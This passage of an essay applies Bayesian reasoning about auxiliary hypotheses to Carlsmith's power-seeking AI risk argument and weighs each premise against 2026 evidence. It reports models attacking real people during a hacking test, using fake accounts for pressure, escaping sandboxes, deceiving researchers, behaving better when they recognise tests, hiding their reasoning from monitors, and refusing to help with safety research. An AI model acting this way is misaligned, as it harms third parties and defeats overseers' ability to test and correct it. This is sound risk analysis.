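The third row of the table assumes that models recognise tests and behave better because of it (claim C). If the researcher gives C a probability of 50% and treats it as independent of H and A, the probability of good behaviour if H and A are both true is 0.45, halfway between 0.1 and 0.8. The probability of H then falls to 0.56. If she gives C only 20%, the probability of H falls to 0.44. So C protects H only to the extent that she has reason to believe C.

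She can look for such reasons without first settling H. Evaluators already measure test awareness in 2026 models. They can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, and compare its behavior on obviously artificial and realistic tasks. If models could not tell tests from real use, she should lower her credence in C, and her credence in H should fall towards 0.32.

An auxiliary hypothesis seems to be fair, rather than an immunising move, mainly if the person using it has a credence in it and can say what would change that credence, other than the needs of the claim she is defending. It becomes an immunising move if she treats it as certain whenever a test goes well and drops it whenever a test goes badly. She might also meet each negative result with another auxiliary. For example, if models can't recognise tests, she says they are hiding the ability, and if researchers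 find no sign of hiding, she says their tools don't work. Lakatos allowed his imaginary Newtonian to do much the same, provided that astronomers could check each suggestion. But each uncertain, independent claim that an explanation needs makes the explanation less probable. If it needs three such claims, each 50% likely, its probability is only 12.5%.

Good behaviour is itself some evidence for C. If the researcher starts with C at 50%, one well-behaved model should raise it to about 68%, so she isn't cheating when she becomes more suspicious. But the increase depends on how much she believed H to begin with, and critics of the Bayesian method dislike this dependence on prior belief.

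### Objections to the Bayesian answer

Deborah Mayo, one of these critics, calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem" in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996). The teacher supplies the answer, which is that the astronomers were right to blame the tides, and the student has to find probabilities that produce it. If the student exchanges the theory's numbers with the auxiliary's, including the assumptions about how probable the result would be, the blame falls on Newton's theory. The calculation therefore describes how a person with certain opinions would divide the blame, without showing that those opinions are justified.

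She also thinks Dorling's answer is too definite. The mismatch gave astronomers a reason not to condemn Newton until they had ruled out the tides, but they needed evidence about tides to be 99.7% sure that the tides were responsible. Likewise, in the AI example, when A starts at 0.3, good behaviour lowers it to 0.14, so the researcher becomes more convinced that the model isn't capable enough without having measured its capabilities.

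Mayo's alternative is to test the auxiliary separately. When one set of photographs from the 1919 solar eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction about the bending of light, the astronomer Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. He was known to believe in Einstein's theory, which made its opponents more suspicious. But his case against the mirror rested on a detailed analysis of the data, which did not depend on anyone's opinion of Einstein.

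Howson answered for the Bayesians in *Error Probabilities in Error* (1997), defending Bayesian theory as a kind of logic and arguing that Mayo's own rule of inference was unsound. If Bayesian theory is a logic, it can't be expected to supply its own premises, just as deductive logic isn't to blame when a valid argument from false premises reaches a false conclusion. In *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997), Mayo complained that Howson had not answered the objections to the Bayesian solution of Duhem's problem, and listed John Worrall, John Earman and Larry Laudan among those who had raised them.

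Howson's defence seems right about what probability theory is for, but it mostly concedes that a claim held with a probability can be protected. If the theory only requires consistency, a researcher can protect a favourite claim by choosing suitable probabilities. She does have to write them down, and then someone else can argue with them. Carlsmith published a credence for each premise, but he did not say how probable he would find particular observations if the premise were true or false, and much of the protection would come from those probabilities.

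Michael Strevens argued in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question. He proposed counting only the effect a failed prediction has by refuting the combination of theory and auxiliary, so that nobody has to estimate how probable the result was in each of the other cases. For Prout's hypothesis, this means deleting the top row of the table and rescaling the others, which gives 0.78 for the core and 0.13 for the auxiliary, instead of 0.88 and 0.07. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplification is a much stronger assumption than it looks. It is exact only if the result is as probable when the core is false as when the core is true and the auxiliary is false. Strevens defended his approach, but in the Prout example one of those probabilities is twice the other.

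Their objection applies to the AI example too, because it sets the probability of good behaviour at 0.9 in every case except the one where H and A are both true, which may be wrong. If H is true and a model isn't capable enough to seek power well, it might still make clumsy attempts, which is roughly what Carlsmith expects of weaker systems. The more likely we think such attempts are, the less a model's weakness explains its good behaviour. If we lower the probability of good behaviour in that case from 0.9 to 0.7, then with A at 0.3, H falls to 0.57, not 0.63.

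Lakatos would probably have rejected the whole approach. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, quotes him as saying that probabilism "has been degenerating for a long time" as an account of knowledge and never got started as a way of writing the history of science. Lakatos's main target was Rudolf Carnap, who tried to find the rational degree of belief in scientific theories. Lakatos thought Carnap ended up asking only whether a person's beliefs were consistent with one another. Carnap also had trouble giving a universal law any probability above zero, since a law covers infinitely many cases and we observe only some of them. That difficulty does not affect Carlsmith, whose premises are about what will happen by 2070.

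Hartmann doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos, but he thinks Lakatos was wrong about Bayesianism, or at least about its current form. He argues that it is a progressive research programme because it keeps solving problems it couldn't handle before. One is how scientists can learn from indirect evidence, such as a long and unsuccessful search for alternatives to a theory. He also gives Bayesianism a hard core, the principle that people should change their beliefs as little as new information allows. For ordinary evidence, this principle gives the same results as Bayes' theorem, so it gives existing beliefs no extra protection.

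He also admits that the standard theory has no good way to deal with ideas nobody had thought of. If someone invents an auxiliary after a prediction fails, it had no credence beforehand, so she can give it whatever credence would save her theory. This is a good reason to prefer auxiliaries that people wrote down in advance, as Carlsmith did with his argument about warning shots.

### Protection that wears off

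Hartmann's most useful suggestion for Carlsmith's case is that a scientist whose theory faces an anomaly can put a probability on the claim that she will be able to explain it without abandoning the theory. Each failed attempt lowers that probability, and at some point she stops trying.

For example, suppose she is 80% sure that an explanation exists, and that if it does, each year of work has a 50% chance of finding it. Her credence that it exists falls to 67% after one year without success, 50% after two, and 20% after four. Paul Feyerabend asked Lakatos why, if scientists may wait for a struggling programme to recover, they shouldn't always wait a little longer. Here the answer is that the case for waiting gets weaker every year. When she should stop also depends on what else she could work on.

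Giving up work on a theory is different from giving up belief in it. *The Duhem Problem* mentions that James Clerk Maxwell kept working on theories he knew had done badly in tests, because he hoped they would eventually succeed. Similarly, someone could decide to spend her whole career on AI risk and still let her estimate of the risk fall from 10% to 1%. She would then be protecting her choice of work by decision, much as Lakatos described, but not her estimate.

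A claim held with a probability can therefore have some protection, but unlike a hard core, it doesn't need anyone to decide to protect it. The protection follows from other credences, such as a low credence that today's models could show the problem or a high credence that they recognise tests. It can weaken when those credences change. As models become more capable, lack of ability becomes a less plausible explanation for their good behaviour, while test awareness may become a more plausible one. Someone who accepted both changes could find her credence in H moving either way. If she accepted only the change that favoured H, she would be protecting H by decision again, and her use of probabilities would make this harder to notice.

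## What would test each premise, and where each stands in 2026

Carlsmith gave six credences without listing the observations that would change them, so a reader who wants to test them has to work out those observations for each premise. As of December 2026, there is plenty of evidence about the first three premises and very little about the last three.

### What it means to test a credence

No single outcome can refute a credence of 40%. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that alignment would prove difficult and a 60% chance that it would prove easy. An outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose a critic puts Alignment difficulty at 80%. If the premise turns out true, the critic will have given the actual outcome twice the probability Carlsmith did (80% against 40%). If it turns out false, Carlsmith will have given it three times the probability the critic did (60% against 20%).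 Either result would be weak evidence, because Carlsmith made only six forecasts about one future, whereas weather forecasters build up a record over hundreds of days.

Evidence that arrives before the outcome changes a credence through its likelihood ratio. An observation twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false would raise a 40% credence to 57%.

All the credences after the first are conditional, and they work like conditional bets. If someone bets on a horse on condition that it runs, and it doesn't run, the stake is returned and nobody learns whether the bet was right. Similarly, a bet on Alignment difficulty is off if people never become able to build APS systems or never have a strong reason to. On the 2021 numbers, that bet had about an even chance of going ahead, and the bet on Catastrophe had about one chance in twenty. If those numbers were right, the last three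 credences would most likely never be tested.

Carlsmith chose 2070 as the date for judging his claims so that many readers would live to see them "falsified or confirmed". Without a date, no failure to build APS systems could refute the claim that people will be able to build them one day, just as no failure to find an illness's cause could refute the claim that every illness has one.

But he also wrote that the main arguments don't require the systems to arrive within any particular period. The deadline therefore tests his estimate more than his reasoning. If 2070 came and nobody could build an APS system, someone could restate the argument for 2120 and change only the first of the six credences. That wouldn't necessarily be an evasion, because the other five assume that such systems exist, and the systems' absence would be little evidence of what they'd be like.

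### Timelines

One affordable APS system would confirm Timelines, and only reaching the end of 2070 without one could refute it. Each year without one makes the premise less likely, other things being equal. A decade of slow progress in AI would have lowered its probability a good deal, but progress has been fast.

An APS system has to beat the best humans at only *some* of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, which include scientific research, persuasion and hacking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. He found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate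 champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The evidence about hacking is less direct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 leading systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes "an extraordinary pace of development", but beating the best human hackers is a higher standard than improving quickly.

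There are also signs that the best models still need people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card (the developer's published account of a model's tests) for Anthropic's newest model. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work expert teams produced with the model would otherwise have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But the card also reports frequent failures of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that AI makes research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. That is a large effect, but researchers are still doing some of the work.

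An APS system must also plan, and its plans must draw on a good understanding of power over people. Carlsmith's test is whether it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and use that knowledge when it plans. In 2021 he couldn't tell whether a system like GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, planned at all. In 2026 models carry out long plans that depend on what particular people will notice and agree to, as the AISI incident described below shows.

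Whether Timelines is already true depends on how strictly one reads it. Carlsmith said he was erring on the side of including weaker systems, and on that reading the best models of 2026 probably qualify. But he also said an APS system should more or less fully automate the tasks in question, and a model with poor scientific judgement may not do that. Still, with 44 years left until the 2070 deadline, a probability much below 100% is now hard to defend.

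### Incentives

The 20% doubt in Incentives was mostly about whether collections of narrow tools would do the world's work as well as APS systems. Carlsmith noted that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. For example, someone might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of their surroundings, but the cars of 2021 had very little. Learning that APS systems had no special advantage would have substantially reassured him.

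He also quoted the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2018 that people want to get to their destination without driving, not good advice about which route to drive. That argument has held up well. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes companies increasingly using AI systems as agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly check the agents' work as well.

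Alpöge used Claude, a general-purpose model that companies also use for programming and office work, even though specialised tools might have been preferred in research. Specialised systems still exist, but Carlsmith claimed only that there would be strong incentives to build general-purpose ones.

Carlsmith counted by-products as incentives, anticipating a sceptic who accepts all this but says that customers want planning, not an understanding of power. If people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he says, there are incentives to make flammable tables. He expected that training a system on huge amounts of internet text would make it hard to stop the system learning about its own situation. Although nobody buys a model for its ability to detect that it is being tested, the newest models are very good at it.

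Incentives could still weaken. A bad enough accident might push customers or governments away from autonomous agents and back to narrower tools. But the premise only requires strong incentives to exist at some point when people can build these systems, and that already seems true or very nearly true.

### What happens to the total

If both premises go to 100% and nothing else changes, the total is:

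1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

The estimate is then about 9.9%, nearly double the 5.1% of 2021. This increase doesn't require anything to go wrong, only that people succeed at building what they were already trying to build.

The assumption that nothing else changes is doubtful, since early arrival leaves less time to work on alignment. If that raises the 40% for Alignment difficulty to 60%, the total becomes 14.8%. If experience with real systems has lowered it to 20%, the total is 4.9%, close to the original estimate. So whether someone who accepted the original numbers should be more worried in 2026 depends mainly on the third premise, Alignment difficulty.

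### Alignment difficulty

The first two premises are more or less true, so Carlsmith's estimate for Alignment difficulty, which is conditional on them, can now be tested. Evidence for the premise would include models that pass their tests and then seek power anyway, or failures that persist as models improve and developers work harder to fix them. Evidence against it would be a method that takes little effort and stops such behaviour, including in situations that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

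There was little evidence of either kind a few years ago. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found many cases of systems that did what their instructions literally said but not what was intended. In a boat-racing game, for example, a program collected points by going in circles and never finished the race. The review found no public example of misaligned power-seeking.

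Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on the risk. Several said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern, and one agreed that the abilities of existing systems were not very important to their view. Experiments on the systems of 2023 were weak evidence, so it is fair to give them little weight, even though doing so sounds like protecting a belief. But this is fair only if one takes stronger evidence seriously when it comes.

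Stronger evidence came in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a software project run by someone with no connection to the test, and set up fake accounts to press that person to accept it.

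This fits several items on Carlsmith's list of what power-seeking might look like, which includes hacking, impersonating humans and gaining unauthorised channels of influence. It is less clear that the problem lay in the model's objectives. Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated. If that was an honest mistake, the incident was a failure of competence and has little to do with the premise.

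Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the task in a simulation after editing the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person and the internet was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

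They also asked models whether the targeted person was real and looked for bad arguments in the answers. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, and that conclusion let the task continue. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them well. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect the motive was to finish the assigned task. Their account of the cause is tentative because they had no access to details of the model's training.

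This fits Carlsmith's report, in which he expected capable systems to understand what people want and thought the difficulty would be getting them to pursue it. Mythos 5 could identify the attack as wrong and carried it out anyway. But the attack was aimed at getting past an obstacle rather than gaining lasting power, and the philosopher David Thorstad, among others, doubts that such behavior grows into a bid for control.

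Järviniemi and colleagues tested how common the behaviour was by putting eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. They gave each model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and notes on earlier failed attempts. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the exercise and, when it held back, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
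|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried, but mainly because it expected to fail, so its rate of zero is much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. The next two OpenAI models tried more often. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell nearly to zero in later models. If the fall is real, a developer made a severe problem rare within months, which is what one would hope to see if alignment were not so difficult.

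Other tests support the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with the research.

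OpenAI had a worse result in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. This counts for the premise, since one of the best-funded developers built a more capable model and couldn't make it behave well enough in time. It also counts a little against the premise, because Carlsmith stopped at 40% partly in the hope that ordinary testing would catch bad systems before release, as it did here.

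### How far models recognise tests

Good test results are weaker evidence if models behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. How much weaker depends on how often models recognise tests and how they behave when they do. Researchers can now measure both to some extent.

Models now very often recognize tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1–2% for one early-2025 model and 20.6% for later experimental ones. In the AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often, and UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases. So the models with the best results are also the most likely to suspect a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

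A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so it is more useful to measure the effect on behaviour. LessWrong user peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered an obvious chance to do so. Adding one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Hobbhahn reports a similar effect in earlier models, which did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested.

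Anthropic has also looked for this inside the model. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card doesn't report how the choices changed, or by how much.

The extra line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. For a crude estimate of how much test awareness might matter, suppose that Mythos 5.2 recognised every one of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios as a test, and that this cut its misbehaviour by the same factor. Without that awareness, its rate would be about 15% rather than 3.1%. That is still well below the 39% for Mythos 5, which seldom seemed to suspect anything in AISI's scenarios. The two tests are very different, so the 15% could easily be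 wrong. But to explain the whole improvement, test awareness would need a considerably larger effect than the one peralice measured.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of the AISI runs that the results were fabricated. A model that is sure nobody real is involved may do things it otherwise wouldn't, so the 32% for GPT-6 Astra could be too high. But Mythos 5 also said that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

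Researchers can also check on a model by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works, but this is getting harder too. UK AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor and colleagues say that some of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

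None of this measures the premise, which compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with that of building misaligned but attractive ones. A failure rate doesn't show how hard anyone worked to reduce it. The time and money that developers spend on fixing a model would be better evidence. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about two months after shelving its predecessor. If two months of work had fixed the problem, alignment would not be much harder than building the model. If the work had mainly taught the model when to be careful, OpenAI would have built a misaligned but attractive system.

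Someone who started at 40% could reasonably be at 30% or 60% by now, depending mostly on how much of the recent improvement she attributes to test awareness. A modest increase seems better supported than a decrease, because tests have become harder to interpret as the results have improved. But if the newest models behaved as well as they do in tests for several years of real use, where there is no test to recognise, the credence should fall a lot.

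### High-impact failures

Nothing so far has come near the $1 trillion of damage this premise requires. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the July events as serious but says they caused no real-world harm. Carlsmith cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an expensive safety failure, and their direct cost was about $20 billion, one-fiftieth of the threshold.

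Strictly speaking, the incident wasn't even a small example of the premise, because it happened in a test and the premise is about deployed systems. Carlsmith would call it a warning shot. He thought it better for such failures to happen before deployment, when people have more control over the system, but he wrote that they "should get us very worried". Järviniemi and colleagues list similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic has found related problems in Claude models it had already deployed.

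A steady rise in the cost of such incidents would be the clearest evidence for this premise, but it would be hard to detect now because nobody keeps a public total. Keeping one would require separating damage caused by a system's objectives from damage caused by incompetence or by criminals using the system as a tool. Even for Mythos 5 alone, AISI's researchers needed a series of experiments to argue that the model hadn't simply made a mistake.

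The lack of expensive failures so far is only weak evidence against the premise, because agents capable of great damage are new and people still limit what they can access in most jobs. If companies trust agents with more each year and losses stay small, each year should lower credence in the premise by more than the last.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra goes against Carlsmith's expectation that competition would push developers to release risky systems. According to Gangwar, people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so the company gave up something valuable. But one careful decision is limited evidence against a premise that requires only some developers to be careless. Carlsmith pointed out that more developers will be able to build such systems over time, and that the least cautious may be the ones who matter.

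### Disempowerment

If more or less all of humanity permanently lost power to AI systems, that would confirm Disempowerment, but nobody would be able to use the information.

The premise isn't much easier to falsify than to confirm. People would have to recover from a trillion-dollar failure, and even then they might be unsure for a long time whether the recovery was complete. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could behave well long after its release because openly seeking power wasn't yet worth the risk. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and mainly concerns how well people deal with much smaller failures.

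He calls this process correction and gives examples of it going well and badly. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than they should have. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. But although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

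UK AISI's response to its own incident is a small example of correction. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing by October. In a separate case, a model that UK AISI had accidentally given an impossible task tried to cheat by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert, and UK AISI says it did no damage.

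These cases are encouraging but easy. AISI exists to find problems like this, had no product to sell, and could stop whenever it liked. A company whose customers depended on a misbehaving system would find it much harder to switch off, and a government that thought a rival was ahead might not try. Better evidence would come from seeing whether companies or governments correct a failure when doing so sets them back, and whether competitors accept the setback together.

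Some of the indirect evidence is worse. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Carlsmith also thought that correction would be harder if AI began to speed up its own development, since people would have less time to learn from each failure, and METR's estimate suggests that this speedup has started. Someone could use all this to move the 40% in either direction, but the likelihood ratios are close to 1, because people who can handle a few misbehaving agents might or might not be able to handle millions of much more capable ones.

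### Catastrophe

Whether losing power in this way would be an existential catastrophe is mostly a value judgement, so no experiment could settle it. Two people could agree on every fact about an AI-run future and still disagree about whether it had lost most of its potential value.

Facts still have some bearing on it. Carlsmith considers several reasons for optimism, including that the AI systems in charge might be conscious and happy, or might share some human values. Evidence for these could lower the credence of someone who thinks happiness makes a future good, but it would matter less to someone who thinks people must shape a good future for themselves.

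He also rejects the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system will discover what is right and pursue it. He argues that if someone programs a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it should try to win, or to reduce poverty. An observation could also be evidence here if very capable systems with different training all came to want the same decent things, though an observer would need some view of what is decent to notice this.

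Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, and that some of them may have a just claim to political rights. He objects to AI systems forcing this on people who have lost control of them. If people share power, he wants them to choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing.

This distinction is appealing, but it fits poorly with his definition of an existential catastrophe, which depends on how much value the future could have, not on who agreed to it. If AI systems seized control and then created a wonderful world, they would have done something wrong, but it might not be a catastrophe in his sense. The 5% he left over covers cases like this. A reader who thought them more likely and put Catastrophe at 50% would reduce the original total from 5.1% to 2.7%, and no experiment would show that her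 estimate was wrong.

### Which premises can be tested

Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty can each be tested separately. Evidence has already moved the first two close to certainty, and it is moving the third, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it. High-impact failures and Disempowerment can only be tested indirectly for now. Small incidents are some evidence about both, but testing either directly would require the earlier premises to come true, which for Disempowerment includes a trillion dollars of damage. Catastrophe can't be tested in this sense, although facts about AI systems could matter to someone who had already decided what makes a future valuable.

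Timelines and Incentives, the easiest premises to test, can no longer change the estimate much. Together they could multiply the original total by at most 1.9, and nearly all of that increase has already happened. Any large change must now come from the other four premises, where the evidence is harder to interpret, arrives late, or doesn't bear on the question at all. A reader's estimate will therefore depend more on her own judgement in 2026 than it did in 2021, even though she has far more evidence.

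## The revision from 5% to over 10%

Within a year of releasing his report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to over 10%. He has apparently never published new credences for the six premises. He later attributed the change to checking his own numbers rather than to a discovery about AI. He had worked out how confident they implied he was that people would be safe once APS systems existed, and he didn't believe the result.

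### What he published, and when

Carlsmith's estimate in April 2021 was 5%, or 6% to 7% with an allowance for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In March 2022, he told a Harvard audience that his estimate was now above 10%. He said he had become more worried "especially for premises two through five" (Incentives, Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures and Disempowerment), but hadn't really pinned down the new numbers. In May he added a note to the report with the new total and said that his probability estimates had shifted. The six credences in the report are still those of 2021.

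Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares his original credences for the premises with those of a group of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. He did not replace his original numbers for the comparison, though it was an obvious occasion to do so.

Carlsmith's latest published figure seems to date from November 2025, when he explained his move to Anthropic. He gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That could mean anything from 10% to 99%. Unlike his earlier figures, this one has no deadline and isn't explicitly limited to AI systems that seek power, so it doesn't show whether his estimate for 2070 has changed.

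He did give one reason for pessimism there that bears on a particular premise, Alignment difficulty. He had spent a good part of the year writing up the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligent systems, and working through the details had made him more worried. The plan works only if alignment needs little new science, or if weaker AI systems, which might be unreliable or even hostile, can do that science quickly and under heavy commercial pressure. This is a reason to give the premise a higher probability, but he didn't say how much higher.

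### The reason for the change

Carlsmith explained the revision in a 2023 essay on his website. His original report had given the Timelines premise 65% and the whole argument 5%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if APS systems arrive. He then imagined facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, or billions of such machines. He expected to be very scared, and certainly more scared than an 8% chance of catastrophe would warrant.

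Carlsmith could have done this division in 2021. In an appendix, he restated the argument with three premises instead of six and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The last two multiply to 7%, his implied probability of catastrophe if APS systems arrive. He also remarked that his estimate would rise if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems would arrive. But he doesn't seem to have asked himself whether he believed the 7%. Writing the appendix was unlikely to make him question it, because he had tried to make the different versions of the argument agree.

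This explanation includes no new facts about AI. The essay describes events that made the risk feel more real to Carlsmith, such as the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the release of GPT-4, but they all happened after he had doubled his estimate. He asks whether he learned anything between the two estimates that was worrying enough to justify the change, and answers that maybe he did, but he may simply have been wrong the first time.

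At Harvard, Carlsmith had mentioned another concern about the 5%, that using many premises might push the total down (the multiple-stage fallacy). This concern is about the method, and it also doesn't identify which premise's probability was too low.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had made a similar complaint about the 5% as soon as Carlsmith published it. In the comments under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he wrote that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which struck him as far too confident. Carlsmith replied that he took the objection seriously and was open to 5% being too low, but didn't find the objection forceful on its own. He wanted to look at the evidence and arguments, and asked which premises Bensinger would change and by how much.

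Bensinger had also asked what evidence would raise the estimate. Carlsmith said he would raise it if his reasons for optimism came to seem weaker, for example if warning shots looked less likely to help, or if a body of experts as large and well equipped as the one that studies climate change agreed on a much higher number. He mentioned neither when he later explained the revision.

Bensinger objected to the estimate for the whole argument, and one good reason for that estimate to be low is that APS systems may not exist by 2070. The thought that changed Carlsmith's mind assumes that they do exist, which rules out the easiest reason for a low number. But both objections start from a total that seems wrong and leave someone else to find the faulty premise, which is what Carlsmith had asked Bensinger not to do.

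It isn't clear that the revision went far enough to satisfy Carlsmith. With Timelines still at 65%, a total of 10% implies a 15% chance of catastrophe if APS systems arrive, and so 85% confidence in safety. He never said what number would match the fear he expected to feel, and "above 10%" covers a wide range of estimates.

### Which premises could have moved

Many different sets of credences multiply to 10%. The table changes the credence in one premise at a time and leaves the other five at their 2021 values.

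| Premise | Credence in 2021 | Total if this premise alone went to 100% | Credence needed for a total of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% | Impossible |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | Impossible |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% | 78% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% | Impossible |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 78% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | Impossible |

Only Alignment difficulty or Disempowerment could have raised the total to 10% on its own. Either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%, which is a big change of mind. For Disempowerment, it would mean going from thinking that the world would probably recover from a trillion-dollar AI failure to thinking that it probably wouldn't.

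The same total can come from small changes to several premises. If the probability of each of the first five premises rises by about 14% of its old value, Timelines and High-impact failures go from 65% to 74%, Incentives from 80% to 91%, and Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment from 40% to 46%. The product is again 10%.

Carlsmith's remarks at Harvard narrow this down a little. If he left Timelines and Catastrophe unchanged and raised the other four premises by the same proportion, each had to rise by about 18% of its old value. Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment would then each be at 47%. But he didn't say he raised the four equally, and one of them could account for most of the increase.

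Since he said "above 10%", these are the minimum changes for the six premises to reach 10% by themselves. But he may have kept his allowance of one or two percentage points for other scenarios. In that case the six premises only had to yield 8% or 9%, and raising Disempowerment alone to between 62% and 70% would have been enough.

### How far a person can expect to change her mind

Carlsmith thought many people were making a version of his mistake. They expect AI to improve quickly, it does, and they become much more worried anyway. If they had really expected that progress, most of the worry should have come earlier.

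They break the rule that the AI researcher in the earlier example had to obey, that her present credence must equal the weighted average of her possible later ones. The rule applies to changes that come from evidence, and assumes that she trusts her later self to use that evidence properly. She can obey it and still predict the direction in which she will change her mind, though people sometimes think she can't. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. She should be 99% sure that her credence will rise to 100%. She can't raise it in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, and the weighted average of the two possibilities is 99%.

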